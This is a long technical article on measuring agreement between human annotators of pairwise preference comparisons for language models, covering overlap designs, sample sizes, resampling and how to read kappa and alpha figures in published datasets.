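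Even with several annotators, one label from each person isn't enough to tell a slip from a settled opinion. That requires the same person to label the same comparison more than once. If the annotators stand in for a larger population, the agreement coefficient also depends on who took part. Gwet measures this dependence by recalculating the coefficient with each annotator left out in turn.

### Why shared comparisons must link everyone

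Researchers in educational testing have studied overlap between examiners for decades, because examiners differ in strictness and seldom all mark the same candidates. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* (McManus, Thompson and Mollon, 2006) analyses a British clinical exam in which two examiners watch each candidate together and mark separately. If examiner A marks with B, B with C and C with D, researchers can use the differences within each pair to rank all four by strictness.

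If E, F, G and H do the same at another centre, nobody can say whether A is stricter than E. A's marks could be lower because A is stricter or because A's candidates are weaker. If E travels to the first centre for the next exam and marks with A, that single link puts all eight examiners on one scale. The comparison between the centres then depends on E and A alone, so it helps to have more than one link.

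When two teams label different comparisons, it can be hard to tell differences in their habits from differences in the responses. If one team calls a tie on 10% of its comparisons and the other on 30%, the second team may call ties more readily, or its responses may have been closer in quality. Assigning many comparisons to each team at random makes the second explanation unlikely.

However, random assignment can't show whether the teams would agree with each other. If everyone in one team likes long answers and everyone in the other likes short ones, both teams will report 100% internal agreement, even though they would choose opposite responses on a shared comparison.

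One way to check a design is to start with one annotator, mark everyone who shares a comparison with that person, then mark everyone who shares a comparison with someone already marked, and continue until nobody new turns up. Anyone still unmarked belongs to a separate network. McEwen (2015), in *Development of a Software Prototype for Generating and Classifying Incomplete Many-Facet-Rasch Model Designs*, recommends drawing the network before collecting any data. McEwen generated possible designs for eight raters and 24 items, and found that designs with identical numbers could differ greatly in how well they linked the raters.

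The same thing can happen with ten annotators. Each arrangement below uses 900 comparisons and 1,800 labels, with 180 labels from each person.

| Arrangement | Pairs with any overlap | Comparisons each of those pairs shares | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 45 pairs in rotation | 45 | 20 | Connected directly |
| Ring, where each person shares work with two neighbours | 10 | 90 | Connected, mostly through other people |
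| Five fixed pairs | 5 | 180 | Five separate networks |

Arranging annotators in a ring can link many people with few judgments each. *There's More to Groove than Bass in Electronic Dance Music* used a ring of 99 raters. Each rater judged four pieces of music, sharing two with the previous rater and two with the next, and the last rater shared two with the first. But only 99 of the 4,851 possible pairs of raters had any music in common. Comparing people on opposite sides of the ring means adding up about 49 differences between neighbours. Combining both routes around the ring still leaves an error about five times as large as for two neighbours.

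Being connected through other annotators is also not enough to estimate agreement between two particular people. Suppose Ana and Ben match on 80% of a set of comparisons, and so do Ben and Carla. Ana and Carla could match on anything from 60% of the set, if they disagree with Ben on different fifths of it, to 100%, if they disagree with him on the same fifth. To measure their agreement, Ana and Carla have to label the same comparisons.

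Educational tests can link judges who never read the same essay. Winsteps' *Judging Plans and Experimental Designs* describes plans for rating three essays from each of 32 students. Having all 12 judges read every essay took 1,152 ratings. A smaller plan that still linked everyone took 180, and the smallest, with one judge per essay, took 96.

The smallest plan can link the judges because different judges read the same student's three essays, and the analysis assumes that each student has a single level of ability. But the plan would give no agreement figure. A preference project could similarly link annotators by assuming that each system's quality is constant across prompts, but it would still need to give them some of the same comparisons to measure whether they choose the same response.

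### A schedule for ten annotators

Suppose a project has ten annotators and wants each of the 45 possible pairs of annotators to share 20 comparisons. The project then needs 45 × 20 = 900 pairs of labels. A comparison labeled by K annotators provides K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so the project needs fewer labels in total if more annotators label each comparison.

| Labels on each comparison (K) | Pairs from each comparison | Comparisons (N) | Total labels | Labels from each person |
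|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 900 | 1,800 | 180 |
| 3 | 3 | 300 | 900 | 90 |
| 5 | 10 | 90 | 450 | 45 |
| 10 | 45 | 20 | 200 | 20 |

The version with all ten annotators needs a ninth as many labels as the version with two. The gap is smaller if the project would have labelled these comparisons once anyway, because only the labels after the first on each comparison are then extra. There are 900 extra labels with two annotators, 600 with three and 180 with all ten.

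A smaller set of comparisons covers less variety. If 5% of users' prompts ask for poems, 900 comparisons will include about 45 of them and 300 will include about 15. Twenty comparisons will include one on average, with a 36% chance of including none. In that case, the agreement figure would not cover poems, where tastes may differ most.

The estimate of overall agreement also becomes less precise. All three versions yield 900 pairs of labels, but with 20 comparisons, the 45 pairs from each comparison share the same prompt and responses. In the close-calls project from the second section, where true agreement is 68%, the 95% margin of error would be about 11 percentage points with 20 comparisons, 4 with 300 and 3 with 900. Three labels on each of 300 comparisons is therefore a good compromise here, since it requires half as many labels as two on each of 900 and adds only about one point to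 the margin of error.

This method requires a list of triples in which every pair of annotators appears equally often. Ten annotators can't form a list in which each pair appears exactly once, because each annotator would have to meet nine colleagues two at a time, and nine is odd. They can form one in which each pair appears twice. According to ETSU's *2-Fold Triple Systems*, a set of university lecture notes, this is possible whenever the number of annotators leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by three.

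The project can make the list by numbering the annotators from 1 to 10 and starting with the triples 1-2-4, 1-5-9 and 1-3-10. Repeatedly adding 1 to every number, with 9 going back to 1 and 10 staying the same, turns each starting triple into a set of nine. Including 1-4-7, 2-5-8 and 3-6-9 as well gives 30 triples, with every pair of annotators in exactly two. If the project shuffles its 300 comparisons and gives ten to each triple, every pair will share 20 comparisons and every annotator will label 90.

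### Overlap in published datasets

Many well-known preference datasets have no overlap, and others have overlap that is useful for only some purposes.

| Dataset | What people labelled | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| HH (Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data) | 169,352 comparisons | One annotator per prompt |
| PRISM | 27,172 comparisons | One annotator per prompt |
| HelpSteer2 | About 12,000 pairs of responses | Three to five annotators per pair |
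| MultiPref | About 10,000 comparisons | Four annotators per comparison |
| Community Alignment | Sets of four responses, with 233,319 labels in all | At least ten annotators on 2,582 prompts |
| Stanford toxicity data | 107,620 comments | The same raters on each batch of 20 |
| DICES-350 | 350 conversations | All 123 raters on every conversation |

Researchers cannot measure agreement between annotators from HH or PRISM, however large the datasets are. Unlike HH, PRISM identifies the annotator behind each label, so researchers can at least study one person's habits across prompts.

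MultiPref and HelpSteer2 are better suited to estimating average agreement, because they collect a few labels on each of many comparisons and so cover varied prompts. MultiPref's four labels per comparison give six pairs of labels, and HelpSteer2's three to five give between three and ten. As the second section showed, having so few labels per comparison makes it hard to tell close calls from differences in taste.

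Community Alignment, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) present in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, has more labels per prompt but fewer prompts. Its 3,603 annotators live in five countries, and each chose the best of four responses. The 2,582 shared prompts have at least ten labels each, which gives at least 116,190 pairs of labels. The researchers call it the first preference dataset in which several annotators labelled the same prompts, but MultiPref and HelpSteer2 did this earlier. Still, ten labels can show much more than four about how opinion divides on a single prompt.

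The overlap is limited to the first turn of each conversation. The researchers supplied some of the opening prompts, but annotators always wrote the later ones. Two people who start with the same question may choose different answers and then ask different things, so they no longer judge the same comparison. Agreement on the opening turn therefore can't show whether people would agree about how a model handles a follow-up question or a correction. To measure that, researchers would have to give several annotators the same existing conversation and ask them to label its next turn.

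The shared prompts also differ from ordinary chatbot use in the responses offered on the opening turn. Models' usual answers to a prompt tend to express similar values, so the researchers had a model write three responses that represented diverse values and added one default response. This makes the dataset better for finding out what people disagree about, but agreement will probably be lower than it would be on the model's usual answers.

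### Collecting the overlap

A project should draw the shared comparisons at random from the work its annotators do. Suppose 80% of prompts are routine, with 75% agreement, and 20% are difficult, with 55% agreement. The true average is 71%, but a sample with equal numbers of each would give 65%. Oversampling rare kinds of prompt is fine if the project weights each kind by its real share when it calculates the average.

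Annotators should not know which comparisons are shared, because they may take more care when they expect someone to check their answers. In the study of cancer scans, the readers didn't know which cases a colleague would also read. For preference labels, shared comparisons should look like the others and arrive through the same queue. A common set is harder to hide, since annotators who talk to each other may notice that they all had the same unusual prompt.

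Annotators also need to label separately, without seeing or discussing each other's choices. McManus and colleagues describe an older version of their clinical exam, in which the two examiners had to agree on a mark. Only 46.3% of the candidates who saw one examiner passed, compared with 66.0% of the others, even though this examiner worked with ten different partners. A 1974 analysis concluded that the examiner had influenced colleagues. Because each pair recorded only a joint mark, nobody could check what marks the partners would have given on their own.

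The software should randomise the order of the responses separately for each annotator and store that order with the label, for the reasons given in the third section.

Overlap also needs to continue throughout the project. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* (Uto, 2022) cites studies in which some raters stayed equally strict while others changed gradually over hours or days. A preference annotator might likewise tire of long answers after reading several hundred. If all the overlap falls in the first week, the agreement figure will describe only fresh annotators. If Ana labels a comparison in the first week and Ben labels it in the fourth, a mismatch could reflect different tastes or a change over time. The project should therefore include some overlap every week, have people label each shared comparison at about the same time, and record the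 date.

Every label should carry a code that identifies its annotator throughout the project without revealing their name. Pandita and colleagues note that standard evaluation data often lacks such codes. Without them, researchers can still calculate average agreement, but not agreement between a particular pair of annotators. They also can't tell whether the same people are always in the minority, as in the two-tastes project.

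The project should keep and publish individual labels, even if it trains a model on majority labels. The analysis by Zhang and colleagues in the second section would have been impossible without individual labels.

Finally, each annotator should see a few comparisons twice to measure self-agreement. In *Interreader and Intrareader Reproducibility of 18F-Flotufolastat Image Interpretation*, each reader reread a random 20% of the scans at least four weeks later. The memory study in the first section used a gap of only three days. A longer gap makes people less likely to remember their first answer but leaves more time for their tastes to change. Repeats should be as hard to recognise as the other shared comparisons. The project should also randomise the response order again, so that a habit of clicking on one side isn't counted as consistency.

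## How many comparisons to share and how many labels to collect on each

An agreement figure is an estimate from a sample, and its precision depends mostly on how many comparisons the annotators share. Suppose two people label each shared comparison and choose the same response 73% of the time. The standard error of percent agreement, A, is

√[A(1 − A) / N],

where N is the number of shared comparisons. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side.

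| Shared comparisons | Margin for A = 73% | Margin for 2A − 1 = 0.46 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9 points | ±0.17 |
| 200 | ±6 points | ±0.12 |
| 400 | ±4 points | ±0.09 |
| 840 | ±3 points | ±0.06 |
| 7,600 | ±1 point | ±0.02 |

The margin for 2A − 1 is twice as wide as the margin for A, because doubling A also doubles its error. With 100 comparisons, the coefficient could plausibly be anywhere from 0.29 to 0.63.

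Changes in agreement are even harder to measure. Suppose a team rewrites its instructions, and agreement rises from 69% on one batch of 400 comparisons to 73% on another. The margin of error for that four-point rise is about six points, so the new instructions may have made no difference.

### How to divide 1,000 labels

A project with a fixed budget can collect two labels on each of many comparisons or more labels on each of fewer. Ten labels on one comparison give 45 pairs of labels, so 100 comparisons give 4,500 pairs. Pairs from the same comparison aren't independent, because they share the same two responses and each annotator appears in nine of them. The standard error is therefore larger than the 0.7 points that 4,500 independent pairs would give.

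The correct standard error is √(V / N), where V is the variance of the agreement figure for a single comparison. V has two parts. One is the real variation between comparisons, since people agree more about some than others. The other is the chance variation from drawing only K annotators. For a comparison with vote share p and expected agreement m = p² + (1 − p)², the chance part is

2 / [K(K − 1)] × [2(K − 2) × p(1 − p)(2p − 1)² + m(1 − m)].

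Two projects with 73% agreement show how much the answer depends on the data.

In every comparison in the uniform project, 84% of people prefer the same response. Expected agreement is the same for all of them, so only the chance part remains. The value of p(1 − p)(2p − 1)² is 0.0621, and m(1 − m) is 0.1971. With ten labels per comparison, V is (16 × 0.0621 + 0.1971) / 45 = 0.0265, and the standard error for 100 comparisons is 1.6 points.

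In the mixed project, people are unanimous on 46% of comparisons and evenly split on the other 54%. Expected agreement on each comparison is therefore either 100% or 50%, and its variance is 0.46 × 0.54 × 0.5² = 0.0621. The chance part adds only 0.003, because ten labels measure each comparison's agreement quite well. V is therefore 0.0651, and the standard error is 2.6 points.

| Labels on each (K) | Comparisons (N) | Standard error, uniform project | Standard error, mixed project |
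|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |
| 3 | 333 | 1.8 points | 1.8 points |
| 5 | 200 | 1.7 points | 1.9 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1.6 points | 2.6 points |
| 20 | 50 | 1.6 points | 3.5 points |

Three labels are a safe choice for a team that doesn't yet know which case its project resembles. With three labels and two options, annotators can only be unanimous or split two to one, so the overall agreement rate determines how often each happens. The standard error is therefore the same in both projects, and slightly lower than with two labels.

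If every comparison needs one label anyway, a project can divide 1,000 extra labels in several ways. Adding one to each of 1,000 comparisons gives a standard error of 1.4 points, and adding two to each of 500 gives 1.5. Adding nine to each of 111 gives 1.5 in the uniform project and 2.4 in the mixed one.

### What a few labels show about one comparison

A sample that measures average agreement well may still give little information about any single comparison. In the table below, a majority label is correct if it picks the response that most of the population prefers.

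| Population preferring the more popular response | Three labels unanimous | Five labels unanimous | Majority of three correct | Majority of five correct | Majority of nine correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 6% | No majority to find | No majority to find | No majority to find |
| 60% | 28% | 9% | 65% | 68% | 73% |
| 70% | 37% | 17% | 78% | 84% | 90% |
| 80% | 52% | 33% | 90% | 94% | 98% |
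| 90% | 73% | 59% | 97% | 99% | Over 99% |

Three matching labels are weak evidence of consensus. If all three annotators choose the first response, a 95% interval for its vote share runs from 29% to 100%. Ten matching labels raise the lower end to 69%.

Extra annotators improve the accuracy of majority labels most when opinion is moderately one-sided. If 60% of people prefer one option, reaching 90% accuracy would take about 40 labels. Few projects would pay for that many labels on a comparison where people are almost evenly divided.

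Collecting more labels on each comparison improves accuracy but leaves fewer comparisons within the same budget. At a vote share of 80%, a project with 1,000 labels could collect one on each of 1,000 comparisons and get about 200 wrong, or three on each of 333 and get about 35 wrong. The second dataset has about half the error rate but covers a third as many prompts.

Collecting a third label only when the first two differ takes fewer labels than always collecting three. If the first two match, the third can't change the majority, so the majority labels are equally accurate. At a vote share of 80%, the first two differ on 32% of comparisons, so this method uses an average of 2.32 labels per comparison instead of 3.

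However, agreement should be calculated from only the first two labels on each comparison, because the extra labels would distort it. True agreement in this example is 68%. Pooling all the pairs of labels would give 61%, because each disputed comparison contributes three pairs and each undisputed one contributes only one. Calculating agreement within each comparison and then averaging would give 79%, because every disputed comparison now contains a matching pair.

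### How many labels show which system people prefer

Many projects care less about agreement than about which of two systems people prefer overall. They need to estimate the average vote share across prompts. If b is the variance of vote shares between prompts, w is the average of p(1 − p), and T is the total number of labels, the variance of the estimate is

(K × b + w) / T.

Raising K with T fixed never makes this smaller, so for this purpose a label on a new prompt is always at least as useful as another label on an old one. Suppose 80% of people prefer the new system on half the prompts and 30% prefer it on the other half, for an average of 55%. With 1,000 labels, the standard error is 1.6 points with one label per prompt, 1.9 with three and 2.8 with ten. If 55% of people preferred the new system on every prompt, all three designs would give 1.6.

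A second label on the same comparison isn't much cheaper than a label on a new one either, since each annotator has to read the prompt and both responses. It saves only the cost of writing the prompt and generating the responses.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* gives a simple formula for the total. To have a 90% chance of detecting a preference at the usual 5% significance level, a project needs about

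2.63 / (win rate − 0.5)²

labels, not counting ties. That is about 66 labels if 70% of them favour the better system, 263 at 60% and 1,050 at 55%. If annotators call a tie 30% of the time, 1,050 usable labels require about 1,500 in total.

Close contests between models are fairly common. Among 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes each on Arena, six had a win rate between 40% and 60%, and the typical pair in that group needed about 500 votes to show a significant difference. If a smaller test finds no significant difference, the systems may still differ.

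The paper recommends estimating the win rate from a pilot of 30 to 100 labels and entering it in the formula. In its worked example, a pilot of 50 labels has a win rate of 56%, for which the formula gives a sample size of 731 labels. But a pilot that small has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 42% to 70%. It is safer to decide in advance what the smallest difference that matters is and plan to collect enough labels to detect it.

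The paper also suggests using curated prompts, arguing that they produce clearer preferences. The evidence for this is mixed. For the same pairs of models, win rates varied about 1.5 times as much between prompts on Arena as on the curated benchmark MT-Bench. But across all the pairs studied, the median gap from an even split was slightly smaller on MT-Bench (0.285, versus 0.321 on Arena).

### Why published studies recommend different numbers

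Published advice on how to divide a labelling budget seems contradictory. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, recommend one rating per item. Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, also found it better to spread labels widely. By contrast, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, favour more than ten labels per item, and Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, conclude that even five to ten are often too few.

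| Study | What people labelled | Designs compared | What the study estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riley and colleagues | Errors in translations, with three professional raters per document | One rating per document, or two on half as many | The ranking of 13 or 15 translation systems | One rating gave more stable rankings |
| Wen and colleagues | Emotions in dialogue, with three labels per utterance | Labels spread evenly, or three on some utterances and none on the rest | How a panel would label the next utterance | Spreading won in all 15 tests, 14 of them statistically significant |
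| *Forest vs Tree* | Toxicity, safety, offensiveness and job-related tweets | 1 to 500 labels per item, in simulations | Which of two models is closer to people's labels | 1,000 labels or fewer were enough on at least one measure, usually with more than 10 per item |
| Homan and colleagues | Toxicity, hate speech, product reviews and similar ratings | Different numbers of ratings per item at the same total, in simulations | Which of two models is closer to people's average rating | With 1,000 items, at least 25 ratings on each |

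None of the four used pairwise preferences. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* did, but it studied how many labels to collect in total and how to divide them among kinds of prompt, not how many to collect on each comparison.

The studies conflict mostly because they estimated different things. Riley and colleagues wanted to rank systems, which depends on averages over many documents. They simulated repeated studies by drawing from nearly 140,000 ratings, and measured how often every significant difference in one study had the same direction in another. Rating n documents once consistently gave more stable results than rating half as many twice, as the variance formula for comparing systems predicts.

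The number is very different when the goal is to score individual translated segments reliably. Riley and colleagues cite a 2015 study which found that this takes at least 15 ratings per segment. Their own data had only three ratings per item, all from experts, so they could not test larger panels or less experienced raters.

Riley and colleagues also found that stability roughly doubled in the English–German data when the same rater judged every system's version of a document. A preference comparison already has this advantage for the two systems it compares, because one person sees both responses.

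*Forest vs Tree* simulated two models, one that gave answers drawn from the same distribution as people's labels and one that had some random noise mixed in. It looked for the smallest number of labels that could show which model was better. The result depended heavily on the measure. When it scored each model by how often its most common answer matched the majority label, four of the five datasets did best with one or two labels per item. When it compared the full spread of answers, the best number per item was between 40 and 240.

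In simulations with one especially common answer, the best number of labels per item for matching the majority also rose with the number of possible answers, from 1 with two answers to 10 with five and 80 with twelve. A forced choice between two responses has only two possible answers, so this result favours labelling more comparisons over collecting more labels on each.

Korn and Welty (2026) summarise the finding similarly in *Building better AI benchmarks*, recommending more items for matching a majority vote and more raters for capturing the range of opinion. Their headline that three to five raters are "not enough" fits only the second purpose well.

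The low totals in *Forest vs Tree* should also be read with caution. On the toxicity data, the full-spread measure needed only 1,000 labels at 120 per item, which is about eight comments. So few items could be enough because the simulation added the same proportion of noise to every item. A real model may be worse only at poems or arithmetic, and eight prompts could easily miss that. The simulated models also gave as many answers to each item as people did, so a larger K provided more information about the models as well as the annotators.

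Homan and colleagues used a similar simulation with numerical ratings. Suppose people's ratings of an item have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the worse model's average is off by up to 0.1. The average human rating has a standard error of 0.09 with five ratings, nearly as large as the difference the test is meant to detect, and 0.02 with 100 ratings. This explains why, for shifts of up to 0.1, six of the seven datasets gave the clearest results with 100 ratings per item.

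Homan and colleagues needed between 2,000 and 100,000 ratings in total, depending on the dataset, to compare average errors with shifts of up to 0.1. With shifts of up to 0.2, they needed between 200 and 10,000. A recommended number of labels therefore means little without the size of the difference it should detect. Homan and colleagues also cite earlier work suggesting that training data, unlike test data, benefits more from new items than from repeated labels.

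In Wen and colleagues' test, the concentrated design left some utterances with no labels, which put it at a severe disadvantage when predicting what would follow them. In a separate experiment, more relevant to repeated labelling, they predicted one annotator's label from other annotators' labels on the same utterance. A second label was clearly useful, but less so than the first. In the IEMOCAP dataset, seeing one label raised the probability assigned to the correct answer by about 79% on average (using the geometric mean), and a second raised it by a further 25%. The corresponding gains were 78% and 20% in the second dataset, and 20% and 7% in the third.

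Some developers want to train a model to predict vote shares instead of majority labels. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, studied this with 3,113 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether one sentence followed from the other. Training on ten labels per pair achieved 87% to 95% of the improvement over majority labels that training on all 100 did, measured by how closely the model matched the spread of human answers. The model needed 20 to 50 labels per pair to learn which pairs people would disagree about. Kohli kept the number of pairs fixed, so the study doesn't show whether the money would have been better spent on labeling new pairs.

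For two-option preference labels, a reasonable starting point is one label per comparison to rank systems, two or three to measure average agreement, and at least ten to study how annotators split on particular comparisons. The last figure is the least certain because it comes from tasks that used other kinds of labels.

The evidence is mixed on whether directing extra labels to the comparisons that need them most works better than spreading labels evenly. Wen and colleagues trained a model to predict where another label would help. Allocating labels by its predictions beat an even spread at every budget in two datasets, but not in the third, where it was significantly worse at one budget. Simple rules based on the model's uncertainty did no better than an even spread in most cases, and sometimes did worse. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* proves that when all kinds of prompt are about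 equally informative, no allocation can do much better than labelling each kind in proportion to how often it occurs.

### Why repeated annotators make results less certain

The margins so far apply when every label comes from a different, randomly chosen person. In practice, an annotator may label hundreds of comparisons and apply the same tastes to each one, so those labels contain less information about the population than the same number of labels from separate people.

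In the two-tastes project, 80% of people always favour one style. Suppose we estimate that 80% from ten annotators who label 100 comparisons each. If the 1,000 labels were independent, the standard error would be 1.3 points. But each person's 100 labels all reveal the same preference, so the sample is effectively only ten people, and the standard error is 12.6 points.

Most cases are less extreme. If each annotator gives m labels, and two labels from the same person have correlation ρ, the variance increases by a factor of

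1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 100 labels per person and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 5.95, so 1,000 labels from ten people are equivalent to about 168 independent ones. More labels from the same ten people could never raise that above 200, because each person can contribute the equivalent of at most 1/ρ, or 20, independent labels. Exceeding that limit requires more annotators.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* tested for correlated votes on Arena and found almost no effect on the margins of error. However, it grouped votes by prompt, and few prompts on Arena recur. The test therefore can't show whether votes from the same user are correlated.

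Agreement figures have the same problem. With ten random annotators in the two-tastes project, the number who prefer the less popular style varies by chance, which gives average agreement a standard error of about 16 points. As with fixed teams, labelling more comparisons doesn't reduce this error. Reducing the margin to ±3 points would take nearly 1,000 annotators. In the slips project, where annotators are interchangeable, ten would be enough.

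The right margin also depends on what the project wants to claim. If the same ten annotators will label the whole dataset and the project only wants to know how often they agree, it can ignore the uncertainty from having recruited them rather than other people. The margin has to include that uncertainty if the project wants to describe people in general.

### Three ways to resample annotators

A bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in a result by repeatedly drawing new datasets from the existing one, with replacement, and measuring how much that result varies. In the study of batched raters from the previous section, Pandita and colleagues compare three ways of doing this.

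- Keep raters across all items. Draw a set of items and a set of raters, then use every label those raters gave to those items. This requires a fully crossed design.
- Draw raters separately for each item. Draw a set of items, then draw raters for each one from the people who labelled it. This works with almost any dataset but ignores the fact that the same person labelled many items.
- Keep raters within batches. Draw whole batches, then items within each batch, then one set of raters to use for all of that batch's items.

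One study measured how many labels it took to detect random changes to a simulated model's answers, using the fully crossed DICES-350 data and the batched Stanford toxicity data.

| Dataset and measure | Answers changed | Labels needed, raters drawn separately | Labels needed, raters kept together |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350, majority label | 30% | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| DICES-350, majority label | 20% | 25,000 | Over 50,000 |
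| DICES-350, spread of labels | 30% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| DICES-350, spread of labels | 20% | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Toxicity, majority label | 30% | 500 | 2,500 |
| Toxicity, majority label | 20% | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Toxicity, spread of labels | 30% | 500 | 1,000 |
| Toxicity, spread of labels | 20% | 1,000 | 2,500 |

Keeping raters together never reduced the number of labels needed and often increased it. Even where the totals are equal, the evidence was weaker. For majority labels in DICES-350 with 30% of answers changed, 5,000 labels gave a p-value of 0.045 when raters stayed together and 0.019 when they didn't. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the models were equally good.)

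*Forest vs Tree* and Homan and colleagues both treat labels on different items as independent, so their recommended totals are probably too low for projects where each annotator labels many items.

Researchers should choose the resampling scheme that matches how they assigned the work. If all annotators labelled the same comparisons, researchers can resample both comparisons and annotators. If fixed teams labelled separate batches, researchers should resample whole batches. Rotating pairs or triples of annotators don't fit any of the schemes neatly, and Pandita and colleagues note that overlapping designs may need a different method. One option is to resample comparisons and add Gwet's check of leaving out each annotator in turn.

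Another problem with resampling annotators is that it inflates agreement. A draw with replacement can include Ana twice, and her label will always match itself. With ten annotators, one pair in ten would match a person with themselves, raising a true agreement of 68% to about 71%. The program should leave those pairs out.

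## Interpreting an agreement figure

Suppose two annotators choose the same response in 73% of comparisons, which gives an agreement score of 0.46 after correcting for chance. Researchers often call such a score "moderate" or check whether it passes 0.667. Both practices come from fields where people were trying to find a right answer, and neither accounts for how much the score depends on which comparisons are used and how ties are treated.

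### Where the usual cut-offs come from

The adjectives used to describe kappa values come from a 1977 paper by the statisticians Landis and Koch. They called kappa "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80 and "almost perfect" above that. They described these divisions as "clearly arbitrary". Their example was two neurologists diagnosing multiple sclerosis.

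Krippendorff's cut-offs began as the policy of a 1969 study of violence on television. The team reported a variable if its reliability was above 0.8, and drew only very cautious conclusions if it was between 0.67 and 0.8. Krippendorff later suggested the same policy in a textbook on content analysis, where coders apply written definitions to texts or broadcasts. When two neurologists or two coders disagree, at least one of them is usually wrong, but two people can prefer different answers without either being wrong.

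When annotators have two options and the responses are named at random, the coefficient is 2A − 1, so each cut-off corresponds to a fixed percent agreement. The last column below gives the split of opinion that would produce that agreement if every comparison had the same split.

| Cut-off | Percent agreement needed | Split of opinion on every comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21 ("fair") | 60.5% | 73 to 27 |
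| 0.41 ("moderate") | 70.5% | 82 to 18 |
| 0.61 ("substantial") | 80.5% | 89 to 11 |
| 0.667 (Krippendorff, cautious conclusions) | 83% | 91 to 9 |
| 0.80 (Krippendorff, reliable) | 90% | 95 to 5 |

Most developers would call an 80–20 split on every comparison a clear preference, yet its coefficient of 0.36 is merely "fair".

The coefficient also depends on the number of labels and how they are coded. With four equally common labels, 75% agreement is enough for a coefficient of 0.667. Ana and Ben's 84% agreement gave 0.68 ("substantial") when their choices were coded by randomly assigned names, but 0.11 ("slight") when the same choices were coded by system.

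*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) shows how much these choices can matter. Six people compared 120 pairs of answers from six models. The researchers left out one person who agreed less with the others (0.49) than they did among themselves (0.56). For the remaining five, alpha was 0.47 with ties included, and kappa averaged 0.68 when both annotators picked a side. In 63% of their disagreements, one annotator called a tie and the other picked a side.

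The way the labels were coded also raises both coefficients. The researchers recorded each label as the name of the preferred model, or a tie, so the chance correction used seven possible labels, although annotators had only three choices for any one pair. The 0.56 appears to be percent agreement, because together with an alpha of 0.47 it implies an expected agreement of 17%, which is plausible for seven labels. If the two models in each pair had been randomly named A and B, expected agreement would be at least 33% and alpha at most 0.34. Annotators who both picked a side would have matched at most 77% of the time, so 2A − 1 would be at most 0.55. Each coefficient would drop one category on the verbal scale, and the second would no longer pass the 0.667 threshold.

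Chance can also change the adjective when the sample is small. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), two reviewers marked exam answers against 200 criteria and reached a kappa of 0.82, which counts as "almost perfect". Two more disagreements would have lowered it to "substantial". *What Users Cannot See* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.80 between two experts who rated how much emotional support soothed the user. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.58 to 0.90, which covers three of the five adjectives.

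### What published projects have found

Agreement figures in the low seventies go back at least to two papers from OpenAI. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), hired annotators compared summaries of Reddit posts and agreed with each other 72% of the time in the training data. On a subset that the researchers also labelled, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4). These last two figures are too close to show that the researchers agreed less with each other than with the annotators.

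Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, covered a much wider range of prompts and had people rank four to nine responses at a time. Agreement was 72.6% among the annotators who produced the training data and 77.3% in a second group, hired without the screening test that the first group had passed. The second group may have had more similar tastes or been given easier comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues called both figures "quite high" and compared them with the 73% agreement between Stiennon's researchers, although that figure came from a different task.

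Recent projects cover a wider range of tasks. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) collected three labels on each of 400 comparisons of dementia-care conversations. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) asked which of two arguments was more persuasive. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three people compared 100 pairs of reasoning paths on four set criteria. *ReFigBench* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) had people compare PowerPoint slides in which AI agents had tried to reproduce a scientific figure.

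| Source | What people judged | Ties | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Summaries of Reddit posts | Dropped | 72% between annotators, 73% between researchers |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Responses to varied prompts | Not stated with the figure | 72.6% and 77.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025: MultiPref | Responses to chatbot prompts | Allowed | Quadratic-weighted kappa 0.268 |
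| Zhang and colleagues, 2025: HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness of each response, from 1 to 5 | Equal scores allowed | Quadratic-weighted kappa 0.389 |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, 2026 | Research reports | Not stated with the figure | 71.4%, Fleiss' kappa 0.428 |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts*, 2026 | Persuasive arguments | Not stated with the figure | 56.0%, alpha 0.118 |
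| *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, 2026 | Dementia-care conversations | Three labels allowed | Fleiss' kappa 0.52, alpha 0.59 |
| Fan and colleagues, 2026 | Reconstructed slides | Allowed, but not stated how counted | 59.1% |
| *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, 2026 | Answers from six models | Included, then dropped | Alpha 0.47, then kappa 0.68 |
| *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, 2026 | Reasoning paths | Two kinds of tie | Fleiss' kappa 0.71 |

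Readers can't rank these projects by the last column because the projects used different statistics and different rules for ties. The two coefficients in the dementia-care study's row probably differ because alpha included partial credit for near misses. With 1,200 labels, they would be almost identical without that partial credit.

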